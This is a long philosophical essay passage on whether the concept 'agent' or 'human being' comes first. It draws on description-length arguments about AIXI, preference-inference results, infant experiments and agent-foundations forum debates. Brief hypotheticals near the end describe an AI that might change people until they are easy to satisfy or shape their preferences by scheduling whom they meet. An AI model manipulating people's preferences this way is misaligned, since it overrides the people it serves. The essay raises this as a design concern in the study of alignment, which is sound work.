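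Excluding rigged languages on principle requires saying which languages are natural, and Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nobody has managed to do so. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight computing machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. One could instead accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but one would then have to choose the reference machine. A human-first theorist might suggest that a language with "human" built in is the natural one for creatures with our brains. If so, its naturalness is evidence about the order in which we learn concepts, and the natural language for Martians would presumably have "Martian" built in.

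The choice of machine matters even more for the equation. In the example with two environments, a different machine might give the first a description of 10 bits and the second a description of 3, and then agent B would beat agent A. Leike and Hutter prove that this problem is general and that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a machine on which a very short program describes an environment that permanently stops all reward once the agent breaks the rule. With the machine for that example, AIXI will do nothing for as long as it expects a little reward from doing so. By the corresponding measure of intelligence, doing nothing scores as close as you like to the maximum. By the original measure, an AIXI built with an unlucky choice of machine can score close to the minimum.

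Bad starting assumptions do less harm in pure prediction, because the data arrive whatever one predicts and gradually correct the assumptions. An agent sees only the results of what it does, so the AIXI that does nothing never finds out that the threat was false. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

This weakens the claim that one short equation describes *the* ideal agent, though it doesn't change the length of the descriptions of "agent" or "human being". The K in the equation stands for complexity relative to some machine. Until we choose that machine, the equation describes a family of agents, some of which do nothing. The equation is so short partly because it leaves this choice open.

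### Pointing

We identify human beings by pointing at a few of them or saying where they are, not by reciting a genome. Pointing can take very few bits if the program has the world as an input and needs only an address. About eight billion people are alive, so 33 bits are enough to give each of them a different number. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes another 59. An address of fewer than 330 bits can therefore locate Ana, compared with the 2,000 bits we supposed for "agent".

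An address picks out only Ana, though, and we want a concept that covers everyone else. "Things like this one" could mean women, mammals or objects in the same room. We can be more specific by using ancestry. Every human being now alive shares an ancestor with Ana who lived within the last million years, and no chimpanzee does, so "every living organism that shares an ancestor with Ana from the last million years" picks out the living human beings without describing any of their features. The program would also need instructions for recognising organisms and parents, but these would presumably take fewer than 600 million bits.

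We can also point at agents, say at Ana, a spider and the larva of a sponge, and add "and everything like these". But descent is less help here in saying what "like" means. The closest common ancestor of these three has only animals as descendants, so the group leaves out bacteria, which some theorists count as agents. A group that goes back far enough to include bacteria also includes oaks and mushrooms, and no group based on descent includes companies. Pointing therefore helps more with "human being" than with "agent", and if a program may use pointing, "human being" could have the shorter description.

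This should worry an agent-first theorist who relies on length, but it gives the human-first view little support. Ana's 330-bit address contains no information about what she is like, and an address of the same length could locate a stone. Someone could use Ana's address to find her without understanding anything about human beings. If a description can be that short and uninformative, it is hard to see why having the shortest one would make a concept basic.

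The defender can forbid pointing and require that a program contain everything it needs. This rule is reasonable if we want to know how much structure a thing has. But a program can still simulate the universe from its beginning and then go to Ana's address, as in the LessWrong argument. The program's length depends on physics. If short laws and a simple starting state fix everything that happens, the program might be quite short. If chance plays a part, the program must also record the outcomes of chance events, and that record could be longer than any genome. It would be strange if we had to settle this question of physics before we could say whether "agent" is prior to "human being".

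### Savings in both directions

The agent-first theorist may have dependence in mind rather than size. If human beings are one kind of agent, someone who already has a description of "agent" should need less to describe a human being. We can measure this with *conditional* description length, written K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as an input. Having y shortens the description of x by K(x) − K(x | y).

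Suppose that with "agent" as an input, the description of "human being" shrinks from 1,000,000 bits to 999,500, a saving of 500. One might hope that the saving in the other direction would be different, so that we could tell which concept depends on which. But the savings are equal. A theorem called the *symmetry of information* states that, apart from a small error,

K(x) − K(x | y) = K(y) − K(y | x)

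The idea behind the theorem is that the shortest description of two things together has the same length whichever we describe first. If we start with "agent", we need 2,000 bits for it and then 999,500 for "human being", for a total of 1,001,500. If we start with "human being", we need 1,000,000 bits for it, so "agent" must take the remaining 1,500. (In the exact version, the second description takes as input the shortest program for the first thing rather than the thing itself.)

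| | Length alone | Length given the other | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Human being | 1,000,000 | 999,500 | 500 |

A saving of 500 bits is 25% of the description of "agent" but only 0.05% of the description of "human being". The proportions differ entirely because the second description is much longer, and we would find the same pattern between any short description and any long one that overlap a little. A human-first theorist therefore can't conclude from these proportions that "agent" depends more heavily on "human being" than the reverse.

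Even the largest possible overlap between the two descriptions would not settle which concept comes first, because the numbers would be the same on either view. If the saving were 2,000 bits, a program given the description of "human being" as an input would need almost no extra bits to produce "agent". The agent-first theorist would explain this by saying that a human being is an agent with a great deal added, so the description of a human being already contains the description of an agent. The human-first theorist would say that we get the concept of an agent by starting from a human being and leaving things out.

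A photographic negative and its print illustrate the same limit. Both take about the same number of bits to describe, and a very short program can turn either into the other by swapping light and dark. Comparing the lengths of their descriptions therefore can't show that the print was made from the negative. Also, the thing with the shorter description is not always more basic in explanation. A tree explains its shadow, even though the shadow's outline takes far fewer bits to describe than the tree.

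The defender has a better argument if she considers many descriptions at once. Programmers who need the same few lines in many places write them once, as a routine, and then refer to the routine. Suppose that a routine for "agent" takes 2,000 bits, that it shortens the description of each kind of agent by 500 bits, and that each reference to it takes 10. If human beings were the only kind described, the routine would make the total longer, since it would add 2,000 bits and save only 490. The total becomes shorter once there are five kinds of agent, and with a hundred kinds the routine saves 47,000 bits. In the shortest description of all the kinds together, the entry for "human being" would then refer to "agent", and the entry for "agent" would not refer to human beings.

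This is close to what people mean by priority in definition, and it explains why it matters that spiders and ants are agents too. But nobody has done the calculation, and the result might not support the defender. Ants and human beings share much that has nothing to do with acting, such as cells, proteins and some genes. The routines that shorten the description most might correspond to "cell" or "animal", and what remained for "agent" might be too little to justify a routine of its own. Including companies and chess programs, which have no cells, would make a routine for "agent" more likely to be worthwhile, but whether they are agents is one of the points in dispute.

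### What a person's behaviour leaves open

Many definitions of "agent" require goals, so an observer who wants to find the agents also has to find their goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity fails as a guide to the goals of creatures that make mistakes, as human beings do. Simplicity looks like the right guide here too because of cases like Ana's. She walks to the kitchen every morning and drinks a cup of coffee, and the simplest explanation is that she wants coffee.

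They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns what it wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. Suppose Ana resolves to eat no cake and then eats two slices. Several pairs of planner and reward fit what she did:

- She wants to avoid cake, but her planner has a weakness for sweet things.
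- She wants to do exactly what she did, and her planner is perfect.
- She wants nothing, and her planner is a fixed set of habits.
- She wants the opposite of what she did, and her planner always makes the worst possible choice.

We would normally accept only the explanation that mentions a weakness. Simplicity does not rule out the other three, even though they look contrived, because each comes within a small constant of the shortest possible length. The explanation on which Ana's planner is perfect adds only a few bits to a description of her behaviour: "she gets a reward for doing what this description predicts, and she does whatever brings the most reward." The explanations by habit and by reversed wants also add only a few bits. No pair of planner and reward that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than the description of it, because running the planner on the reward produces the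 behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept is probably longer than these three. It includes the information that the second slice was a mistake, which can't be determined from the behaviour alone. If the description of Ana's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, the contrived explanations might take 1,000,100 and the sensible one 1,010,000. An observer who always prefers the shorter explanation will then choose wrongly, even after watching everything she does.

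The explanation on which Ana has only habits matters most for the concept of an agent. If it is right, she has no goals and so isn't an agent under a definition that requires them, and its length gives us no good reason to reject it. Orseau and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when comparing a goal with a rule, and responded by adding penalties for long computations. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. For instance, the observer might assume that what people say they want is some guide to what they do want, or that regret is a sign of a mistake.

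Most of us make these assumptions about each other without noticing. A human-first theorist can claim that they depend on the human case, since we know what regret means only from our own lives. That may be true of Ana. But when a biologist decides that a spider lunged at a piece of dust by mistake, she relies on her knowledge of what spiders eat, not on anything like regret. The assumptions we need to find a creature's goals seem to come from knowledge of that kind of creature, and for the spider they need not come from knowledge of human beings.

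## What infants understand first

If people learn what an agent is from the human case, infants should see goals in what people do before they see goals in anything else. Psychologists have tested this prediction. One theory that starts from people, Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" account, begins with the infant itself. It holds that infants imitate by matching the movements they see to movements they can make. By acting, they also learn which mental states accompany their own movements, such as wanting a toy while reaching for it. They then infer that others who move as they do have similar mental states.

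György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think infants start with a general scheme that can apply to anything that moves. The scheme relates a thing's movement, the result it brings about and the obstacles in its way, on the assumption that the thing will reach the result as efficiently as the obstacles allow. Anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates the scheme with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of mind. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants' earliest explanations are of the first kind, and that children later extend these into explanations by beliefs and desires.

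Luo and Baillargeon (2005) derive conflicting predictions from these two types of theory in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* If infants learn about goals from people and gradually extend what they have learned, young infants should attribute goals only to human beings. If infants have a specialised system that responds to features such as self-movement, they should attribute goals to non-human things as well.

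### What a longer look means

Infants can't say what they expect, so most experimenters measure how long infants look at events. They show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant gets bored and looks for less time, often half as long as at first. Then they show two new events. If infants look longer at one, the experimenters infer that it differs from the old event in a way that matters to infants, or that it goes against what they expected.

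Longer looking is hard to interpret because an infant may look longer simply because something in the scene looks new. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes a continuing dispute about whether infants have special expectations about objects and agents or only respond to visible features of the displays. Researchers also disagree about whether a longer look shows only that the infant has noticed something surprising or also that the infant wants to find out why it happened.

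Good experiments reduce the problem by making the unexpected event look *more* like the old one. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies, following a plan registered in advance. According to a summary by OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience programme at Johns Hopkins University, an infant's age best predicted how long it looked at unexpected events, while how quickly it had got bored earlier in the experiment best predicted how long it looked at visually new ones. If infants looked at unexpected events only because they looked new, the same factor should have been the best predictor of both. This supports the method in general, but it doesn't show what infants expected in any particular experiment.

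### Hands, circles and a box

Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment on infants and goals in 1998. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants of six and nine months watched a hand grasp one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, even though it followed the same path as before, as if they had noticed which toy was the goal of the original reach. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when a rod about the size and shape of an arm touched the toy instead.

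The human-first view predicts this result, and other findings also fit it. Infants stopped responding to the change of toy when a metallic glove disguised the hand. Nine-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as having a goal only when they could see a human hand holding it. But Gergely and Csibra can accept these findings, because a rod or a claw shows little sign of moving itself. An adult who saw a claw pick up a toy would also look for the person working it.

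A better test uses something that doesn't look human but seems to act on its own. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a barrier. Once the infants were bored, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. A second group, who had watched the circle jump with nothing in its way, did not expect it to go straight in the test. The jump therefore surprised the first group because it was no longer the efficient way to reach the large circle, not simply because it was a jump.

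Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, combined the two designs. Nine-month-olds saw something go around a wall to reach the only object on display. When a second object appeared, they looked longer if the thing that had moved went to the new object than if it went to the old one in a new place, as if they expected it to go to the old one. Infants showed no such expectation if the wall was missing from the start, so that the same roundabout route served no purpose.

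Luo and Baillargeon tested five-month-olds with a box that appeared to move by itself. The box repeatedly went to one of two objects. After the objects changed places, infants looked longer when the box went to the other object. At the time, five months was also the youngest age at which anyone had found infants attributing goals to people, so on this measure infants did not attribute goals to people any earlier than to a box.

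Human hands do have an advantage on another measure, prediction. By about seven months, infants who watch a hand reach for an object often look at the object before the hand gets there. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* reports that they don't make the same prediction for a mechanical claw until a few months later, and that they predict best for actions they can perform themselves and for agents they have often watched. However, infants may predict a familiar movement faster than an unfamiliar one and still understand both as having a goal. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of experiments with robots, also finds mixed results. Infants can identify the goals of a humanoid robot from six and a half months. At twelve months they look where the robot looks but, unlike with a person, they don't expect to find an object there.

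### A furry object that answers back

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, used a measure that doesn't depend on surprise. Twelve-month-olds, like older people, tend to look where someone else is looking, and the experiment tested whether they would do the same for something that was plainly not a person. Each infant spent a minute facing either an adult stranger or a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. Some versions of the object had eyes, a nose and ears, and others had no face. In some versions it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved. In others it beeped and flashed just as often, but on a schedule taken from another infant's session, so it wasn't responding to the infant in front of it.

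The person or object then turned 45 degrees toward one of two lamps. Johnson and colleagues counted the infant's looks in that direction and subtracted those in the other direction. They tested 83 infants and used the results of 80.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Looks in the direction of the turn, minus looks the other way |
|---|---|---|
| A person who responded | 15 | 1.62 |
| An object with a face that responded | 13 | 1.54 |
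| An object without a face that responded | 20 | 1.35 |
| An object with a face that did not respond | 13 | 1.18 |
| An object with neither feature | 19 | −0.46 |

The first four averages are reliably above zero, but the last is not reliably different from zero. All versions of the object had the same body and turned in the same way, so infants weren't just following a shape or a movement. Infants did not follow the person reliably more than the responsive object with a face, although a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed in groups of 15 and 13. Adults in a separate study divided the cases in the same way. In the three conditions where infants followed the object's turn, adults said, for example, that it was looking around the room. In the remaining condition, most described a brown thing that made a noise and turned.

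A human-first theorist can object that infants learn about faces and turn-taking from people, so they may have followed the object because it resembled a person in these ways. Johnson and colleagues answer that this explanation has to specify which resemblances count. A faceless object that beeps doesn't look like a person, so the resemblance has to be abstract, such as responding to what others do. As with Wittgenstein's "behaves like", a list of such features need not mention human beings. But by twelve months infants have spent a year seeing and hearing people talk, so they may still have learned the list *from* human beings, and the two theories disagree about whether they did.

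Responding to others may not be a single feature, either. Beier and Carey (2013) studied infants who only watched something respond to someone else. Whether these infants treated it as an agent depended on the context, and Beier and Carey concluded that infants use a different mechanism when something responds to them directly.

Meltzoff and Brooks raise another difficulty for the idea that infants simply look wherever an agent turns. When an adult turns toward one of two identical objects, infants follow the turn more often if her eyes are open than if they are closed. The rule is therefore too simple, because it leaves out something infants know about human eyes. This is compatible with their following a faceless object, since having no eyes is different from having them closed.

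### Learning by acting

Meltzoff's main comparison of people with machines, published in 1995, tested eighteen-month-olds. The children watched an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell, with a hand slipping off one end. When the children were given the toy, many of them pulled it apart, although they had never seen anyone succeed. They did not do this after watching a mechanical device make the same movements. Meltzoff concluded that eighteen-month-olds see goals and intentions behind what people do but not behind the movements of things.

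But the device lacked most of the features that Susan Johnson and colleagues found to matter. In 2001, Johnson and two other colleagues reported that fifteen-month-olds also completed actions that a toy orangutan had tried and failed to do. The toy is not human, but it has a face and hands, so the result leaves open how much like a person something has to be for infants to do this.

The "like me" account also predicts that acting helps infants understand what others do. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (2005), Sommerville, Woodward and Needham tested this with infants too young to grasp things well. They put Velcro-covered mittens on thirty three-month-olds, who could then pick up a toy bear and a ball by swiping at them. Half of the infants used the mittens for 200 seconds before watching a version of Woodward's display in which the actor also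 wore a mitten. The other half watched the display first.

Eleven of the fifteen infants who acted first looked longer when the actor reached for a new toy than when she reached along a new path, compared with four of the fifteen who watched first. The response was stronger in infants who, while wearing the mittens, had spent more time looking at the toys and touching them at the same time (a correlation of 0.57). Neither the time they had spent only looking at the toys nor their skill at handling them without mittens made a reliable difference.

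This experiment supports the account, but Sommerville and colleagues point out another explanation. The infants may have learned that mittens make toys stick, and so paid more attention to which toy the mitten touched. In that case, watching someone else use the mittens should have helped just as much. Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 three-month-olds who used mittens with 30 who only watched, and found that using the mittens had an effect that watching did not. In a further study with 30 infants, the benefit carried over to a new setting only to a limited extent.

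Later work makes it less clear how the mittens help. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 studies and found strong evidence that training with mittens improves infants' understanding of other people's actions, but the evidence that it improves their own reaching was too mixed for a firm conclusion. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, then studied 96 three-month-olds in Sweden and found that two weeks of daily training with mittens did not improve infants' reaching. If training helps infants understand others without making them more skilful, the benefit may come from producing an interesting result on purpose, or from a change in what they pay attention to.

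Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants don't need experience of reaching to infer the goal of someone else's reach. Three-month-olds who could not yet reach had no expectation about whether a person's reach was aimed at an object or at a place. But if they saw someone reach for the same object wherever it was, they inferred that she was after the object, and if she always reached to the same place whatever was there, they inferred that she was after the place. This counts against the claim that infants must start from their own actions, but not against the claim that they start from people, since every reach these infants saw was a human one.

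### Which results have held up

Most of these experiments used between 13 and 20 infants in each group, and groups that small can easily produce a striking result by chance. Infants also drop out, as in the mittens experiment, where 17 more began but cried and could not finish. In 2015 researchers founded ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat influential infant studies on a large scale. It now has over 800 members in more than 50 countries. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of a decade of this work, reports that some findings replicate well and others do not, and that current methods have limitations that larger samples can't remove.

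The finding that infants connect a human reach with its object is well supported, because many laboratories have repeated it. The finding that infants expect efficient movement is also well supported. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* tested it again with 24 twelve-month-olds, who saw an agent either go straight to an object or make a needless detour. The infants looked longer at the detour, and the data were about 324 times as likely if infants have this tendency as if they don't.

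There is less support for claims about what infants make of an agent beyond its goal. That experiment was a check within a larger study, which found no sign that infants understand helping as making things easier for someone else. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists five papers that failed to replicate the well-known finding that infants prefer helpers to hinderers. It did find the preference in eleven-month-olds, but measured where they looked instead of what they reached for.

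There is also evidence against the idea that infants see a goal in anything that starts moving by itself. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* collects results in which self-started movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to see a goal, many of them from control conditions that few people had noticed. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the faceless object that didn't respond also seemed to turn by itself, yet infants did not follow it.

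Recent accounts often combine the two theories. *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* describes a growing view that infants understand action in more than one way. They use what they know from their own movements, and for unfamiliar actions they also use cues such as whether something moves by itself, has a visible effect or reaches the same end in different ways. Neither of the predictions that Luo and Baillargeon set out is quite right, because infants can attribute goals to nonhuman things in their first year but are often quicker or more thorough with people.

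### Little people, or things with goals?

An infant that expects a circle to take the short way may be treating it simply as something with a goal, or as a little person. Adults talk about moving shapes as if they were people. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with an opening flap. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* recounts that most viewers described the shapes as human beings taking part in a connected story, and that later researchers obtained similar results with other adults and with children.

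The film shows how readily adults use human terms, but it can't show that they have no wider concept of agency. A human-first theorist can take the viewers' descriptions as evidence that we see the human case even in a triangle. But the viewers knew that triangles are not people, and English has few words for describing a chase that don't apply first to people or animals.

Infants have no such terms, and some evidence suggests that they don't treat a moving shape as a person in other respects. According to *There's something inside*, infants who see a plain self-moving box show no surprise when it turns out to be hollow. They expect it to have insides only if it has features such as fur or if they have seen a person interact with it socially. They seem able to attribute a goal to the box without attributing an animal-like body to it. This poses a problem for the suggestion that they see a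 little person. An agent-first theorist who claims that infants have the concept of an agent faces an equal problem, because a thing with a goal and nothing inside may not be an agent.

How far the circle, as infants see it, falls short of being an agent depends on the definition. Gergely and colleagues borrowed Dennett's phrase "the intentional stance" for the title of their 1995 paper, but Csibra and Gergely argued three years later that infants ascribe no beliefs or desires to the circle. On that view, the circle as infants see it fails List's definition, which requires both. It comes closer to Frankfurt's purposive movement, which counts as action only if the creature itself guides it. Infants go some way toward seeing people as guiding their own movements, since they don't assume that one person will share another's goal. It is much less clear whether they think of a circle's goal as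 belonging to the circle.

It is also possible that infants have no single concept of an agent. They may have one set of expectations about things that move efficiently, another about things that respond to them and a third about eyes, and combine these only later. In that case, neither "agent" nor "human being" would come first in learning, at least if "human being" means more than a set of familiar faces and hands.

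Tests of even younger infants don't settle the question. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that within days of birth infants prefer to look at faces, and also at simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. There is no known age at which only people attract them. But preferring to look at something doesn't amount to attributing a goal to it, and by the age at which infants do attribute goals, they have spent months with their caregivers. A five-month-old's expectations about a box might therefore come from a general scheme or from a very quick generalisation from its parents. Separating these explanations would require infants who had seen boxes act but had never seen people do so, and even then the result would concern only the order of learning.

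## Where researchers in agent foundations choose to start

Unlike infants, researchers who build theories of agents can choose which concept to start with. *Agent foundations* is the attempt to say in general terms what agents are and how they reason, and most of its researchers hope to make AI safer. For example, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) introduce their formal definition of agents in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* by saying that they want AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intended.

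*61. Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* (2025) proposes beginning such a general study with an agent's parts, on the grounds that agents are things in the world and that understanding their parts and how they fit together means understanding most of the agent. But an amoeba, a human being and a chess program all have parts, so researchers still have to decide whose parts to study.

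Much of the field grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. By one forum commenter's admittedly crude account, MIRI started from perfect agents such as AIXI, rather than from any of the three, and then tried to shrink them until they could fit in the universe. One reason to start there was that a well-developed theory of ideal rationality already existed. Another was that a superintelligent AI might resemble a perfect agent more than it resembles an amoeba. The commenter thought that this plan had partly stalled and that some researchers were moving toward natural systems instead.

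### Starting from amoebas

A LessWrong post claims that nobody can understand human agency without understanding the agency of an amoeba. It argues that the two differ in degree, and that anyone who thinks only humans are real agents is close to saying that people have souls and other animals don't. The post grants that we can observe human agency from the inside, but argues that natural selection made our view of ourselves good enough for survival, which does not require accuracy. That view also raises puzzles about free will and the redness of red. The post concludes that AI researchers should begin with simple creatures, or even nonliving things.

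Critics replied that a simple creature may not be a simple *agent*. One compared the claim to saying that nobody can understand digital addition without studying the clay tokens that Mesopotamian accountants used. The critic argued that practising counting is a better way to understand addition, because the tokens come with irrelevant historical detail. An amoeba similarly comes with irrelevant chemistry and does hardly any logical inference, whereas people sometimes write down the logic they are using. A defender of the post answered that we already understand addition, but our position with agency is more like having only a mysterious board of blinking lights. In that position, going back to clay tokens might be a sensible way to find out what the board was doing.

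Which of them is right depends on whether an amoeba does a simpler version of what people do or something different, which the critic called an open question. Biologists haven't settled it either. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) reports that some biologists ascribe agency only to humans, because humans decide by conscious deliberation, while others think all living things have it.

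Another commenter suggested that agency may appear only above some level of complexity, and asked why we should not also discuss the agency of electrons if amoebas count as agents. The reply was that perhaps we should, since a theory ought to begin where agency first appears.

The participants also disagreed about whether agency depends on what a thing is made of. One relied on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which living things stay alive by reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. To do this well, they need an internal model of their surroundings. In a person, the model is in the brain's wiring, and in an amoeba it could be in the chemical switches that control its genes. An opponent objected that engineers have long built machines that reduce prediction errors, so a walking robot would count as a living system. The supporter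 answered that the robot would not be alive unless it also gathered material to repair itself, but accepted that any category wide enough for both amoebas and people will include such robots. If so, an amoeba is just one convenient example. Studying one material closely may still help, though one participant left open whether that would work better than thinking about agency in the abstract.

Simple examples don't make the concepts clear by themselves, either. Everyone in the discussion knew how a thermostat works, yet they disagreed about whether it contains a model of the room. One said that the model is implicit in the design, because turning on the heater when the room is cold makes sense only if heaters warm rooms. Another replied that the engineers have this knowledge and can state it if asked, but that it isn't anywhere in the thermostat. Researchers may have the same dispute about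 an amoeba even after they learn how its parts work.

If amoebas aren't agents, researchers who start from them will learn about biology and, at best, about something that agents need and amoebas lack. Stankozi (2023), in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, describes a less obvious problem. Any living thing looks very active compared with dead matter, so people who start from bacteria tend to ascribe agency too freely, while people who start from human beings tend to require too much and miss abilities unlike their own. She recommends moving back and forth between the two, much as we can judge a child's abilities better by comparing her with both a baby and an adult. This should help researchers notice their own bias, but it won't tell them where agency begins, because the right answer may not be halfway between two biased estimates.

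### Listing what agents have

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing as owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, gives cats and countries as examples of agents and calls human beings the central case. It is natural to predict what future AI will be like by imagining a very clever human being and asking what would change if it were a machine. He warns that this may build in assumptions that are true only of humans. The main one is that agents are *unitary*, meaning that in practice nobody can divide them into parts that work separately. He starts instead from four features that he expects agents in general to have:

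- *Goals* are what the agent is trying to achieve, such as getting a cup of tea.
- *Implementation capacity* is the means to act on the world, including tools, money and employees.
- *Situational awareness* is an understanding of the circumstances, including which facts matter.
- *Planning capacity* takes a goal and a description of the choice, and produces an action that should serve the goal.

One person can have all four, but people already get some of them from each other.

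| Arrangement | One side supplies | The other side supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A client asks a coach for advice | Client: goals, awareness, means to act | Coach: planning |
| A patient follows a doctor's prescription at home | Patient: goals, means to act | Doctor: awareness, planning |
| An employer orders a website | Employer: goals, awareness of why the site is needed | Employee: local awareness, detailed planning, means to act |
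| A doctor treats a patient in a coma | Patient: goals | Doctor: everything else |

In the last row, the patient is not currently an agent but still contributes a component of one. Cotton-Barratt calls whatever connects the components *scaffolding*. In software, it may be a program that passes text from one AI model to another. He thinks AI could make such divisions more common and more complete. Google Maps, for instance, already plans routes without itself having the goal of reaching the destination.

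If he is right, people who start from the human case will prepare for the wrong kind of AI. He could be wrong, though, because the components may be harder to separate than the list suggests. He concedes that it may be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, but that shows only that a creature with goals can temporarily set them aside. A commenter added that capable agents make plans to improve their awareness, so parts that developed together will probably work better than parts from different sources. If a planner did have goals, anyone who trusted it because it supposedly had none could be in danger.

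The list may also depend more on the human case than it appears to. A person making tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, plans and acts, but it is hard to say what would count as an amoeba's capacity to plan. *Decomposing Agency* drops the assumption that agents are unitary, but it may keep other assumptions that also come from the human case.

A reader of the essay proposed a general feature that seems to owe nothing to people, a boundary that lasts. The technical term is a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that separates what is inside from what is outside in the following sense:

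P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives you no more information about the outside. The reader added that the boundary must enclose an interior. A rock supposedly doesn't qualify because a push on its surface moves the whole rock, so it is all boundary.

A sceptic tests proposed definitions of agency by asking whether they count a black hole as an agent, and the reader conceded that this definition might. The reader had also claimed that anything with a lasting boundary has to learn about its surroundings. Someone had looked for a proof of this but found only one worked example, which did not obviously generalise. Another critic imagined a species of bacteria in perfectly uniform surroundings and argued that it would eventually lose any machinery for observing those surroundings but go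 on living. The proposal avoids starting from human beings, but it may count black holes as agents and exclude some bacteria.

### Human beings who fall short of the ideal

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Humans are not agents* that people do not meet an idealised definition of an agent. He later explained that by "agent" he meant something that maximises the expected value of one clear utility function and is in practice separate from the rest of the universe.

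In his example, a person prefers not to live beyond a hundred, but every year wants to live until the next, and predictably always will. The two wishes are compatible at forty but conflict at a hundred, and if the yearly wish always wins, the result is a wish to live forever. The person may never have thought about which preference they would prefer to follow. Suppose there are two philosophers, one who argues for long-term preferences and one who argues for short-term ones. Whichever the person meets first will permanently persuade them.

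Somebody has to schedule the person's first meeting. A scheduler who wants to give the person what they want can't use the person's preferences as a guide, because the schedule will determine those preferences. Armstrong points out that an AI that helps people while learning what they want would often be in this position.

A commenter objected that textbooks describe an agent as something that works toward a goal, without requiring it to keep the same goal forever. On that definition, the person in the example is an agent whose goals change. Armstrong accepted that his sense of "agent" was narrower and promised to be clearer. He also pointed out that *some* utility function fits all the decisions a person makes in a lifetime. The commenter replied that if a random glitch made him act slightly differently in two years, a different function would fit his life, and he wouldn't care.

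Armstrong wanted a stable function because an AI that has to satisfy whatever people happen to want could succeed by changing people until they are easy to satisfy. An AI with a fixed target would have no reason to do that.

The example is a problem for agent-first theorists who define agents by the ideal, because neither human beings nor spiders would then be a kind of agent. These theorists can say that people approximate agents, though Beard objects to treating real creatures as imperfect versions of an ideal. Or they can define "agent" more loosely and keep the ideal as a tool, much as physicists use frictionless surfaces.

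If an AI's designers wrongly assume that people are ideal agents, the AI will look for a settled preference about living past a hundred, and may create one by arranging the wrong meeting. The opposite mistake, ignoring people's goals, also causes problems. One contributor to the forum argued that we should predict people by their tendencies instead of their goals, since most people repeat the same routines every day. That works until something disrupts the routine. When a woman's usual road is closed, she takes a street she has never used before, which is hard to predict without knowing where she is going.

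### Pointing at the species

Someone who can't say what an agent is may still be able to say which things are human. So a participant in an online discussion of ideal agents proposed a limited version of AIXI whose goal would be to find out what human beings want and help them get it. Its designers would have to tell it what a human being is, and that human beings are evolved animals with limited powers of reasoning and preferences of their own. The participant expected *Homo sapiens* to be easy to identify, because its members are genetically so similar and because such concepts can be translated between very different pictures of the world. Even the ancient Greeks' earth, water, air and fire roughly match solids, liquids, gases and plasmas.

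The main objection was that an AI might identify the human species perfectly and know everybody's preferences without caring about them or acting on them. The participant answered that the proposed AI would have a built-in slot for its goal, and that the goal put there would be to learn and serve human preferences. This meets the objection only if someone can build a capable AI with such a slot, and the objector thought that connecting abstract designs to real data was usually the hard part.

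The proposal starts with human beings as its target, but it doesn't define agents in terms of them. It needs both concepts, because biology might be enough to find the animals, but the AI has to treat them as agents to find out what they want. The participant acknowledged that agent foundations could help with this step if biology wasn't enough.

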